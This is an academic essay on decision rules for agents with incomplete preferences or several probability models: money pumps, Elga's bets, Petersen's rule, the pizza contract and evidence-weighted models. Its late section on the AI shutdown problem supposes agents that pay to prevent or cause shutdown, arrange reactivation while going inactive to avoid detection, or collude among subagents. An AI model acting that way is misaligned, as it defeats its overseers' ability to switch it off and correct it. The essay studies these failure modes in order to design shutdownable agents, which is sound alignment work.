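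Gustafsson does not count forgone gains as exploitation, because even an agent with faultless preferences sometimes has to forgo a sure gain. In his example, a trader offers more and more money in an endless series of swaps, but takes it all back, along with an extra payment, if the agent never stops. Wherever the agent stops, it would have gained more by stopping later. This example doesn't excuse the strict step rule, though, because no policy is best in the endless series, whereas an agent that starts with A-minus has only two offers to consider and could have had A by accepting both.

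### Remembering refused options

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a different fix for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent remembers what it has turned down, and it never chooses anything it ranks below one of those options. If it swaps A for B, it has turned down A. When the trader then offers A-minus, the agent refuses, because both models rank A-minus below A. It ends up with B, which at least one model ranks no lower than A.

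The same memory stops the forcing pump. At the fourth offer, the agent has already turned down B, so it may not take B-minus and has to keep A. At the third offer, it can therefore choose freely between A and B. At the second, it may not take A with a fee of 2, because it has already turned down A-minus. At the first offer, refusing can lead only to A or B. Since A is better than A-minus and B is not worse than A-minus, the precautionary rule now requires the agent to refuse.

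According to the essay, this policy makes the agent immune to every money pump that exploits incompleteness. It also never requires the agent to act against a preference, according to the essay, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. The unanimity preference is always transitive, so it meets the first condition. Suppose the agent can take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If Y and Z were both worse than X, it would foresee this and take X. The agent would have to act against a preference later only if the memory rule forbade Y for being worse than X, and the agent preferred Y to the remaining option, Z. But then Z would also be worse than X by transitivity, so the agent would have taken X at the start.

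The memory rule's effect depends on what counts as turning an option down. If the agent refuses the first of Elga's bets and the rule covers only that bet, the agent may refuse the second as well, because in at least one model having neither bet is no worse than having the first. To prevent this, the rule has to cover everything the agent could have reached by accepting, including taking both bets for a certain gain of 5. An agent that refuses the first bet must then accept the second, as the permissive policy rule also requires. So under the broader version of the memory rule, each choice involves comparing whole policies.

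An agent that follows the strict step rule gains nothing from remembering single refusals. It refuses an option only if at least one model does not rank that option above what the agent holds. If the models stay fixed and no evidence arrives, that model's value for the agent's holdings never falls afterward. The agent therefore never ends up with something that every model ranks below an option it refused. Its remaining weakness is that it misses gains, and a rule that only forbids additional choices cannot help it get them.

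### Should past refusals affect present choices?

Elga considers several rules of this kind and rejects them all. Under one of them, which he calls Sequence, a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is rational. He adapted it partly from Caprice, a principle in the philosopher Brian Weatherson's 2008 manuscript *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. Another rule, Plan, requires the agent to form a plan whenever it acts and then to follow it. Under either rule, an agent that refuses the first bet has to accept the second.

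Elga's objection imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In one, she has refused the first bet and someone now offers her the second. In the other, she receives only the second offer. Her beliefs about H are the same in both situations, and so is the money she would win or lose by accepting. Elga argues that everything she cares about is therefore the same, so rationality cannot require her to accept in one situation and leave her free to refuse in the other. One reply is that refusing would break her plan. Elga answers that Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, and he finds a bare rule against breaking plans about as plausible as a bare rule against breaking mirrors.

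Elga also discusses a rule that changes the agent's beliefs instead of its plans. Whenever the agent acts, it drops every model that did not favour the action. Refusing the first bet would remove all models that give H a probability below 0.6, and the remaining ones all favour the second bet. Elga objects that the agent has learned nothing about H by refusing. Under the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make it confident of rain, and putting on a suede jacket would make it confident of dry weather. This is a serious flaw for an AI system, because the agent would discard possibilities that its evidence never ruled out, and its remaining models would then agree for the wrong reason.

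Gustafsson calls the general principle behind the Sally case Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether an option is rational at a given point depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Once the agent holds B, ticket A is gone, and having given it up is a sunk cost. An agent might try to avoid the principle by treating "A-minus after giving up A" as a different, worse outcome than A-minus. Gustafsson replies that if we could redescribe outcomes so freely, any series of choices would count as rational. He allows a distinction between two outcomes only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake.

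Several philosophers have replied to Elga. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, questions whether refusing both bets is irrational. Everyone agrees that an agent should not pick a dominated option from a menu, but Elga's agent is never offered a single choice between taking both bets and taking neither. Chandler adds that whether an agent can bind itself to a whole series of choices depends on its circumstances, which rationality does not dictate. This is a fair defence of an agent that cannot commit itself, but a weaker defence of a designer, who can decide whether to build that ability in.

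Chandler's second reply is that Elga ignored how an agent's later choices affect the value of its earlier ones. He considers an agent that is certain it will choose rationally at the second offer, keep the same beliefs about H, and remember its first choice. If this agent judges options by their worst model, it accepts at least one bet, and with Elga's numbers it takes both. Once it holds the first bet, it accepts the second because doing so raises the value under its worst model from −5 to 5. If it had refused the first bet, it would refuse the second too and end with 0.

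A rule that lets the agent choose any undominated option fails the same test. In Chandler's example, one model assigns H a probability of 0, the other assigns it a probability of 1, and the agent expects to take the second bet half the time whether or not it takes the first. Under the model that assigns H a probability of 1, refusing the first bet is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5. Accepting is worth more under the other model, so neither option is dominated and the agent may refuse. It may then refuse the second bet too. Chandler's reply therefore defends the use of several models only if the worst-case rule replaces unanimity.

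Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also conclude that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that gives the right answer for Elga's bets, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to resolve. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, argues that Sud's rule and those of Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard share a defect. Under all three, it is hard to make sense of an agent that consistently avoids unknown odds over a series of choices, although such caution is one of the main reasons for using several models.

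The Sally argument also applies to the strict step rule, even though that rule ignores past refusals. Under the rule, an agent that holds A and can swap it for B keeps A, while an agent that holds B and can swap it for A keeps B, even though both face the same two results. If an agent cares only about results, what it holds should matter no more than what it once refused. Bewley's view that rationality permits inertia but doesn't require it answers this objection.

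The same answer is available for the memory rule, at least when the rule only settles choices that the models leave open. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, following an adopted plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He accepts that this policy violates separability only when someone presents it as a requirement of rationality. His case for precaution still stands as an argument about what rational agents may do, since an agent that follows such a policy could abandon it without being irrational. *There are no coherence theorems*, by contrast, is about what capable artificial agents will in fact do. If the memory rule lets an agent protect itself from every pump of this kind without acting against a preference, the agent has a good reason to adopt it, whether or not rationality requires it.

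That seems the right standard for a designer, who can write the rule into the program and check that the agent follows it. But once an agent has turned down A, it will reliably choose B over A-minus and so behave as if it preferred B, even though its models still disagree about which is better.

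## Does agreeing on a policy turn the agent into an expected-utility maximiser?

If an agent remembers the options it has refused and every choice it makes looks like a settled preference in this way, an observer may be unable to tell it from an agent with a single probability distribution. The designer would then have built several models and still ended up with the standard agent.

### What an agent gains by choosing among plans

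In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned the idea of remembering refused options into a precise rule for whole plans, which he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point in the decision tree, the agent may follow a plan if the plan meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans still available.
- No acceptable plan that the agent had at an earlier point was better.

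*A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Richard Bradley, 2015) introduces strong maximality, a rule that removes every option that is worse than another available one, and then every option tied with one already removed. Under the unanimity preference, the second step removes nothing more, because any option that ties in every model with a dominated option is itself dominated. The strongly maximal plans are therefore the undominated ones.

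With the tickets, the second condition forbids the agent from taking A-minus after giving up A. With Elga's bets, it forbids the agent from refusing the second bet after refusing the first. Petersen's rule can therefore serve as a step-by-step version of the permissive policy rule.

Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never forgoes a sure gain. He tests his rule on three kinds of agent that differ in how they move through the tree.

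One kind of agent replans at every node. If the tree contains no chance events and the agent knows its layout, a plan that is permissible at the start stays permissible as the agent follows it, and the agent can reach every undominated result and no others. For this to hold when there are chance events, Petersen also needs to assume that the agent values a plan by averaging over the contingencies it covers, that its preferences stay stable from one node to the next, and that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.

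Another kind of agent works backward from the end of the tree. When several continuations are acceptable at a node, it solves the problem once for each and then compares the solutions. Petersen proves that strong maximality alone does not make this agent invulnerable. Backward induction compares options locally, so taking neither bet can be acceptable once taking both is no longer among the options being compared. Dynamic Strong Maximality brings the earlier options back into the comparison. It also lets Petersen drop the assumption that probabilities don't depend on the agent's plan, so the result covers cases where someone predicts the plan and acts on the prediction.

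The last kind of agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out whatever happens. By construction, such an agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start, so Petersen gives no formal proof.

The simplest of these results is enough for the tickets and the two bets, because the agent learns nothing between offers. Applying the results takes more care once the agent receives evidence. Petersen's agent has one set of probabilities, and its preferences are incomplete because it has several ways of valuing outcomes. The agent here has several sets of probabilities and one way of valuing outcomes. With White's painted coin, for example, an agent that replans after the toss must remember which policy it chose. If it checked only that its next action belonged to some undominated policy, it could refuse the bet whichever side showed.

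Petersen's *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople lists as a forthcoming journal article, returns to the tension between incomplete preferences and consistency over time. It characterises the most permissive rule of this kind for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites his earlier result against the claim that rational agents must maximise expected utility. According to that paper, rationality requires only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that some complete and coherent ranking agrees with all of them. The unanimity preference always passes this test, because any single model's ranking is such an extension. It is harder to say whether choosing a policy commits the agent to one particular extension.

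### Every undominated policy has its weights

If the agent has finitely many models and may choose its policy by lottery, then every undominated policy maximises some weighted average of the models' values.

The proof is geometric. Each policy has a list of expected utilities, one for each model. With two models, each list is a point in a plane. Because the agent may randomise, any point on the line between two available points is also available, so the available points form a convex set. The points that are higher than an undominated policy p under every model form another convex set. The two sets do not overlap, because a policy at a shared point would dominate p. A straight line through p (a hyperplane if there are more models) therefore separates them. The tilt of the line gives the weights. None of the weights can be negative, because the upper set extends without limit as any one model's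 expected utility increases. No available policy lies above the line, so none has a higher weighted average than p.

Conversely, if a policy maximises a weighted average, no other policy can be better under every model, because such a policy would have a higher average.

Since the models share one utility function, these weights have a simple meaning. For weights w_m that sum to 1,

Σ w_m E_m[u(p)] = E_M[u(p)], where M = Σ w_m m.

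The weighted average of the models' expected utilities is the expected utility under the weighted average of the models. An undominated policy is therefore optimal for some ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the agent's utility function and a single distribution M.

For the two bets, let w be the weight on model 1, which assigns H a probability of 0.1, and let 1 − w be the weight on model 2, which assigns H a probability of 0.8.

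| Policy | Weighted value | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 17.5w − 5 | w is at least 4/7 |
| Both | 5 | w is between 2/7 and 4/7 |
| B alone | 10 − 17.5w | w is at most 2/7 |
| Neither | 0 | never |

The averaged probability of H is 0.8 − 0.7w, which equals 0.6 at w = 2/7 and 0.4 at w = 4/7, so taking both bets is optimal for a single agent whose probability for H lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each undominated lottery is also optimal for some w. For example, taking both bets with probability 0.8 and A alone with probability 0.2 is optimal at exactly w = 4/7, where the two options tie.

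Randomisation matters because without it a policy can be undominated and yet not be best under any weighting of the models. Suppose the agent must choose one of three policies with the values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) under its two models. None is better than another under both models, so all three are undominated. If the models have weights w and 1 − w, the policies' weighted values are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no expected-utility maximiser with these models would pick (4, 4). If the agent can randomise, it can toss a fair coin between the other two policies, which gives expected values of (5, 5) and so dominates (4, 4).

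Simple bets can have these values. If the models give H the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, a bet that wins 15 when H is false and loses 5 when H is true is worth 10 under the first model and 0 under the second. A bet that wins 15 when H is true and loses 5 when H is false is worth 0 and 10. The third policy is a guaranteed payment of 4. An agent that refuses to toss coins may take the guaranteed payment, which the standard agent would not do. An agent that cares only about unanimity has no reason to refuse, because tossing a coin to choose between the bets is worth 5 under both models, though many people would find the refusal sensibly cautious.

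The result also covers the strict policy rule. If some policy beats the status quo under every model, then some undominated policy does too, at least in a finite tree with lotteries. The rule selects such a policy, which is best for some weights on the models. If no policy beats the status quo under every model, the status quo is itself undominated, so it is also best for some weights. The strict step rule doesn't guarantee this, since with Elga's bets it leads the agent to take neither bet, which isn't best for any weights.

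### The weights move as evidence comes in

What happens to the weights after the agent has started to follow its policy? Andrew Critch answered a more general version of this question in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). He considers two people who build a machine to act for both of them, although they have different beliefs and different utility functions. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no alternative improves on for both. Critch shows that, after any history h, such a policy must go on to maximise

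w₁ P₁(h) E₁[u₁ | h] + w₂ P₂(h) E₂[u₂ | h],

where P₁(h) is the probability that the first person's beliefs gave to the machine's observations so far, given its actions. The machine judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's initial weight by how well their beliefs predicted what it saw, so influence moves toward the better predictor.

Both people accept this at the start because each expects to be the better predictor. Each gives up influence in futures they consider unlikely and gains influence in futures they consider likely. A machine with fixed weights would not make this trade, and both would expect to do worse. Critch contrasts this with John Harsanyi's result, in which a group's utility is a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities. Fixed weights are adequate when everyone has the same beliefs.

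When the parties are models that share one utility function, the shift is Bayes' rule applied to the average M. In the coin test, the two models give heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the test is right 80% of the time. With starting weights of one half each, the average probability of heads is 0.5. The test points to heads with probability 0.32 under model 1 and 0.68 under model 2, so if it does point to heads, these become the new weights. The updated models give heads probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.94, and the new average is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94, or 0.8. A single agent that started at 0.5 and updated on the same test result would also reach 0.8.

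This changes how much protection a cautious model provides. Suppose model 1 predicts a danger that is unlikely under model 2, and the agent makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely under model 2 as under model 1. If the weights started out equal, model 2 now has 1,024 times the weight of model 1, and the policy will follow model 1 only where the stakes under that model are enormous. Under the strict step rule, model 1 would still have a full veto, because the agent drops a model only if that model gave the evidence zero probability. Someone who thinks the evidence is reliable will consider the policy's shift towards model 2 sensible learning, but someone who fears that the evidence so far reveals little about rare disasters may want model 1 to keep its veto.

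### The pizza contract

With these weights, the chosen policy looks like one an expected-utility maximiser would choose. *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and Lorell (2023), argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to become more like an expected-utility maximiser on its own. Four years earlier, Wentworth had taken the opposite view, arguing that a committee whose members can each block a change is not exploitable and need not have a utility function. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, later persuaded him that such a committee misses gains it could have had.

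In the essay's example, John and David must share a pizza and have different tastes.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David receive, say, three random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. This is the strict step rule with two people in place of two models. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

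Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John would stop vetoing the change from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David would stop vetoing the change from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they would then have a complete ranking of the toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

The contract may still be bad for one of them. If chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni come up far more often than chances to go from mushroom to anchovy, David gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, so that a random draw at signing decides whether each concession takes effect. They set the two probabilities so that anchovy is as likely as it was without the contract, and the only change is that some probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

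For example, suppose John could concede in 20% of cases, changing mushroom to anchovy, and David could concede in a different 40%, changing anchovy to pepperoni. If John always concedes in his cases and David concedes in half of his, each concession changes the topping in 20% of all cases. Each person loses 1 when he concedes and gains 2 when the other does, so each gains 0.2 on average across all cases.

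Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. The unanimity preference is almost always strongly incomplete, since incomparable options typically stay incomparable after a small improvement to one of them. According to the essay, a system with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a randomised contract that improves its expected results, judged by those original preferences. They conclude that such preferences are unstable and that only preferences a utility function can represent are stable. Wentworth and Lorell say they present the core idea and leave a rigorous treatment to others.

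They also point out several gaps in the argument. John and David consider only the next pizza when they trade but the whole series when they sign. This odd combination would make sense, the essay suggests, if a designer or a training process adjusted short-sighted preferences from outside. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, the value of a topping would change with the time left and with what they learn about future offers. The contract would then probably have to fix a policy instead of a ranking of toppings. In that form, the argument gives an agent that uses the strict step rule a reason to switch to a policy rule.

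The most important gap here is that John and David may find no contract they both want unless they agree about which offers are likely. Suppose John expects offers to swap mushroom for anchovy to be three times as common as offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and David expects them to be a third as common. John will sign only if David's concession is more than 1.5 times as likely to take effect as his own, but David will sign only if it is less than two thirds as likely. With these utilities, no contract of this form works once John's estimate of the ratio is at least four times David's.

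This caveat applies more to models than to two friends ordering a pizza, because models that differ about the world may well differ about future offers too. But it limits only the contract. As Wentworth and Lorell note, people with different beliefs can also bet with each other or buy insurance, which may restore the gains. The weighting result also does not require the models to agree about anything. If no policy improves on the status quo under every model, the status quo already maximises some weighted average.

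### Does the agent's ranking become complete?

Thornley, a philosopher who works on the AI shutdown problem, objects in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument considers only a myopic veto rule, and Petersen makes the same point. The agent in the essay looks one step ahead and leaves its default only for something it prefers. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality does neither. This second agent already avoids taking sure losses and passing up sure gains, so no contract could make it better off by its own preferences.

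The objection succeeds against Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising a utility function, because an agent can avoid such strategies while its preferences stay incomplete. But the objection does not settle how such an agent behaves once it has chosen a plan. A separate dispute addresses that question by asking whether trammelling occurs, meaning that the agent's preferences gradually become complete, in effect, as it makes more choices.

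Petersen defines trammelling as a shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. In a section written with Eric Chen, he argues that it does not occur when the agent knows the decision tree or has probabilities for all its possible layouts, though he allows a limited amount when options appear that the agent had never conceived of. He illustrates this with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But both plans were permissible at the start, and the mule picked one arbitrarily, as it was supposed to. Petersen thinks that calling this a completed preference confuses the option an agent happened to choose with one it had to choose.

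In one of his examples, adapted to the tickets, the agent may keep two. It first picks A-minus or B, and then picks A or B-minus.

| Tickets | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-minus and A | 11 | 3 |
| A-minus and B-minus | 6 | 6 |
| B and A | 8 | 8 |
| B and B-minus | 3 | 11 |

Only "A-minus and B-minus" is dominated, so the agent may end up with any of the other three pairs. No single complete ranking allows exactly those three. If w is the weight on model 1, "A-minus and A" is best when w is above 5/8, "B and A" when it is between 3/8 and 5/8, and "B and B-minus" when it is below 3/8. An observer who fits one set of weights to the agent will be wrong about what else it might have done, and possibly about what it will do in the next, unrelated problem.

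Wentworth replies, in the comments on Petersen's essay, that this only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start. The agent picks one of the permissible plans and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He doesn't think it matters that nobody could have predicted which complete preferences it would pick. In his view, safety depends on what the agent does, and there is little value in knowing that it was once free to do something else.

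The table supports both Petersen's point that the agent's preferences leave three outcomes open and Wentworth's point that each of the three is what some expected-utility maximiser would choose. An agent that treats the two picks as separate problems may take A-minus over B and then B-minus over A, since its models disagree both times, and end up with the one dominated pair. To avoid this, it must use the same weights for both picks. This holds in general when payoffs from separate tasks add up, because a policy that maximises the weighted total must maximise the weighted payoff in every task. The more of its future an agent covers with one policy, the more its behaviour resembles that of an agent with a single distribution. If it chooses a new policy for each task, it can use different weights each time, but it may miss gains under all its models.

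Later in the discussion, Wentworth asks whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule would still have a gap between two options in its revealed preferences, meaning the preferences that show in its behaviour. An agent shows such a gap if it refuses to swap A for B plus 1 and also refuses to swap B for A plus 1. The answer depends on what the agent's models predict about the situations it will face.

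Suppose a fair draw gives the agent ticket A or ticket B, and it may then swap for the other ticket plus a bonus of 1. Under the strict step rule, it never swaps, because one model always objects. The complete policies have these values before the draw:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never swap | 4 | 4 |
| Swap only when holding A | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Swap only when holding B | 6.5 | 2.5 |
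| Always swap | 5 | 5 |

The policy of never swapping is dominated. An agent that chooses a policy before the draw will not show the gap, even though its two models still disagree just as much about A and B.

Now suppose model 1 gives the agent an 80% chance of drawing A, and model 2 gives it a 20% chance. Never swapping is then worth 5.2 under each model, and always swapping is worth 3.8. The gap returns, but an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would now show it too. If the models start with equal weights, drawing A raises the weight of model 1, which favours A, to 0.8. Drawing B does the same for model 2, which favours B. The agent keeps the ticket it draws because the draw is evidence about which ticket is better. Under a policy rule, then, an agent can refuse to swap in both directions only where a single agent that learns from the draw could also have refused.

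### Agents that accept shutdown

This dispute began with a proposal for AI agents that neither resist being switched off nor seek it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the result that motivates the proposal. Thornley considers an agent that can press its shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. He assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which options are available, and that it plans by backward induction. Under these assumptions, the agent acts on its preferences over the lotteries that result from its options. It prevents shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on, and causes shutdown if it expects to do better by being off.

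Thornley's theorems also assume completeness, which he proposes giving up. The agent would have no preference between courses of events that end in shutdown at different times, but it would still rank those that end at the same time. It could then be useful in whatever time it has without caring how long that is. A further principle, Timestep Near-Dominance, covers uncertainty. According to Petersen, it roughly requires that the agent not mind moving probability from one shutdown time to another.

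The incompleteness here comes from values, whereas the models in the earlier examples differ in their probabilities. The weighting result applies to both, so if the agent has several utility functions, an undominated randomised policy maximises a weighted sum of them.

Wentworth fears that the agent would start by choosing a plan that ensures the button is pressed or one that ensures it isn't, and would then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen agrees that permitting both plans is not enough for safety, but he thinks it matters because an agent with only one permissible plan would dislike any shift of probability away from that plan, and Timestep Near-Dominance would fail. Thornley's other requirements would still have to keep the agent from touching the button. Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that followed all of these principles and his own rule would behave,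 so he offered his results only as grounds for optimism.

Wentworth also describes how the gap might disappear through trade. Suppose the agent has two ways of valuing outcomes and expects to face one of two equally likely situations. In one, it can spend resources to have the button pressed, for a net change of −1 in the first valuation and +5 in the second. In the other, it can spend resources to stop anyone from pressing it, for a net change of +5 in the first and −1 in the second. The valuations conflict over each move, so under the strict step rule the agent would make neither. But a policy of making whichever move is available raises both valuations by 2 on average, so under the strict policy rule the agent will not leave the button alone in both situations.

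Another participant in the discussion raises the same problem for a single chain of events. An agent starts in a state where nobody has pressed the button and sees a route through a pressed state to a better unpressed one. It might arrange to be switched on again later, then go inactive for a while to avoid detection. In the ticket version, the agent accepts B because it can then trade B for A, which is better than A-minus. Petersen replies that his rule lets the agent stop at B, so neither final result is mandatory. The other participant answers that the first step is still mandatory, even though the agent does not rank A-minus against B.

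The critic seems right on this point. Dynamic Strong Maximality keeps the agent from forgoing a sure gain, but it does so by making the agent switch between options it cannot compare. If one of those switches involves a shutdown button, the safety proposal requires the agent not to make it. Unless a further principle treats the button differently from other steps in a plan, the agent cannot both collect every sure gain and avoid such switches. Timestep Near-Dominance may be such a principle, but it does not follow from the unanimity preference.

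This can happen even if the agent contains no literal committee members. One commenter argues that a single agent could notice that its preferences divide into parts and trade one part against another to gain resources. Petersen doubts that an agent following his rule would have anything to gain this way, but he concedes that collusion looks like the main initial hurdle to building such an agent from separate subagents. Training could have the same effect without the agent intending it. If developers reward results over long episodes, they select for policies that take every available gain, and those policies may cross the gap.

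Benavoli and colleagues model a person as preferring that the robot follow her instruction, whether she tells it to shut down or stay on, instead of relying on shutdown being unranked. They represent this preference with lexicographic utilities, which rank considerations in layers so that no gain in a lower layer can outweigh a loss in a higher one. A robot that plans over whole policies then cannot trade compliance for better performance on the task. They warn, however, that such a preference is hard to learn from preference data.

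## Will the agent carry out the policy its models agreed on?

An agent that chooses whole policies gets the gains described so far only if it carries out the whole policy. Suppose its models agree on the policy of taking both of Elga's bets, and the agent takes A. When B is offered, the agent checks again whether every model ranks taking B above declining it. B is worth −7.5 under model 1, so the agent declines. It now holds only A, which is worth −5 under model 2, less than the 0 it started with.

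An agent that applies either strict rule throughout avoids this result. The agent reached it because it approved A as part of a policy and then judged B as a single action. A developer could easily build in this flaw by accident, since approving a plan and then confirming each step looks like two safeguards instead of one.

### What counts as the status quo?

The second check compared taking B with holding A alone, so it treated the agent's holdings as the status quo. But the agent was also partway through a policy. If that policy is the status quo, refusing B is the change that needs approval. Refusing B gains 7.5 under model 1 but loses 10 under model 2, so model 2 blocks it and the agent takes B.

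| Status quo after taking A | Change that needs approval | Objection from | Result (model 1, model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | Taking B | Model 1 | A alone (12.5, −5) |
| The policy in force | Refusing B | Model 2 | Both bets (5, 5) |

Two of Bewley's three versions of inertia likewise treat the plan already in force as the status quo. He concedes that an agent following a plan made in advance may make choices that look intransitive. But nobody can pump money out of the agent, because one undominated program guides all those choices.

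### Why the models never all object at once

Under fairly ordinary conditions, an agent that drops its policy only when every model approves will never drop it.

Let p be a policy that was undominated at the start, and let h be a history that the agent may reach by following p. Suppose every model m gives h a positive probability P_m(h) and updates by conditioning on it. Suppose also that changing what the agent would do after h affects nothing that happens before h or outside it. Now imagine that, at h, every model ranks some other continuation q above the rest of p. The agent could then have adopted a different policy at the start, p′, which matches p everywhere except that it switches to q at h. For every model,

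E_m[u(p′)] − E_m[u(p)] = P_m(h) × (E_m[u(q) | h] − E_m[u(p) | h]).

Both factors on the right are positive, so p′ was better than p in every model from the start, which contradicts the assumption that p was undominated. In the two-bet example, the history "the agent has taken A" has probability 1 if the agent follows the policy, and switching to "refuse B" at that point is the same as having planned to take A alone. Under model 2, that plan scores 10 lower than taking both bets at the start, and it still does after the agent has taken A.

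Bewley's axioms treat more utility in any single state as an improvement, so every model in the set must assign every state a positive probability. A trained ensemble may contain a model that assigned zero probability to what then happens. That model's difference in the formula is zero, so p′ is not better than p in every model, even though it may be better in all the remaining ones. The designer can prevent this by having the agent, when it first chooses, also exclude any policy if another is at least as good in every model and better in at least one.

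Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, call preferences dynamically consistent if the agent ranks f above g after learning E exactly when it had already ranked "f if E, otherwise g" above g. The unanimity preference meets this condition if and only if the agent conditions every model on E. The paper traces this result to Bewley's later work and to Epstein and Le Breton, and describes it as a kind of folk theorem. Any update rule that produces a different unanimity ranking will therefore make the later vote differ from the plan for some pair of options.

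The proof rules out agreement on a specific replacement, but each model may still rate some alternative above continuing. Suppose continuing is worth 3 under both models, option X is worth 5 under the first and 0 under the second, and option Y is worth 0 under the first and 5 under the second. If the agent asked only whether to reopen the decision, and each model's forecast assumed that the option it rates highest would follow, both would favour reopening. They would then disagree about X and Y. The agent should therefore check specific replacements against both models and keep its policy until both favour the same one.

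### When the guarantee fails

Suppose the agent drops model 2 after taking A. Only model 1 is left, and refusing B is better under that model, so the agent abandons the policy even though it is the status quo. The proof required the amended policy to be better in every model the agent started with, and it was not better in model 2.

An agent can have defensible reasons for discarding models. For example, maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the models that gave the evidence the highest probability. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) lists this rule among those that violate the standard consistency condition. Suppose that between the two offers the agent might observe an event that is independent of H in each model and has a probability of 0.6 in model 1 and 0.3 in model 2. If the event occurs, the agent keeps only model 1 and refuses B; otherwise, it keeps only model 2 and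 takes B.

This is not always a mistake. If the models' forecasts include the discarding rule from the start, taking A is worth 9.5 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, so both approve. Discarding is a danger when the original vote did not account for it, because the models then approved a policy that the agent will not follow.

Adding a model has the opposite effect, because it can only make a unanimous objection harder to reach. Suppose that after the agent has taken A, its developers add a model 3, which gives H a probability of 0.5 and predicts that the seller of B will collect losses but never pay out winnings. Under model 3, taking B brings the total to −2.5, compared with 2.5 for stopping at A. Stopping is better under models 1 and 3 but not under model 2, so the agent takes B. Adding a cautious model can only add refusals at a given choice under the strict step rule, but when the policy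 in force is the status quo, it cannot stop a policy the agent has already begun.

Updating by some method other than conditioning can lead all the models to reject the policy. Suppose a fine-tuning run between the two offers lowers the models' probabilities for H to 0.05 and 0.35, although the agent has learned nothing about H. Bet B is then worth −8.75 according to one model and −1.25 according to the other, so they agree to drop it. Hill distinguishes the preferences an agent expects to have later from those it turns out to have, and he treats consistency as a requirement of rationality mainly for the expected ones. An agent that did not foresee the fine-tuning has therefore not been irrational, but it is still left with only half of a hedge.

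Some update rules instead keep the agent to its plan. Faro and Lefort mention work by Hanany and Klibanoff in which updating depends on the options the agent had and the one it chose. Under such a rule, the agent could drop model 1 after taking A and then take B. But the rule is open to Elga's raincoat objection to changing beliefs because of one's own actions.

The proof also fails if others predict the agent's policy and respond to it, because changing the policy can then change whether the agent reaches a given decision. Suppose a supplier delivers goods worth 10 only if it correctly predicts that the agent will later pay 6. A policy of paying is worth 4, and a policy of not paying is worth 0 because nothing arrives. Once the goods are there, however, refusing to pay is worth 10 under every model and paying is worth 4, so the models agree on abandoning the best policy.

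### When learning widens disagreement

Evidence usually reduces disagreement between models, but White's painted coin showed that it can also increase it. An example adapted from Siniscalchi's *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (2011) shows why. The agent wins 100 if it correctly guesses whether a price will rise or fall. Before guessing, it sees an indicator that points up or down.

| What happens | Model 1 | Model 2 |
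|---|---|---|
| Indicator up, price rises | 0.8 | 0 |
| Indicator up, price falls | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Indicator down, price rises | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Indicator down, price falls | 0 | 0.8 |

Both models give the indicator an 80% chance of being right. If it points up, that chance becomes about 89% under model 1 and zero under model 2. If it points down, the figures are reversed. The models give the same overall chance of a misleading reading but differ on which reading is misleading, so either reading makes their probabilities diverge, which is dilation, as with the coin.

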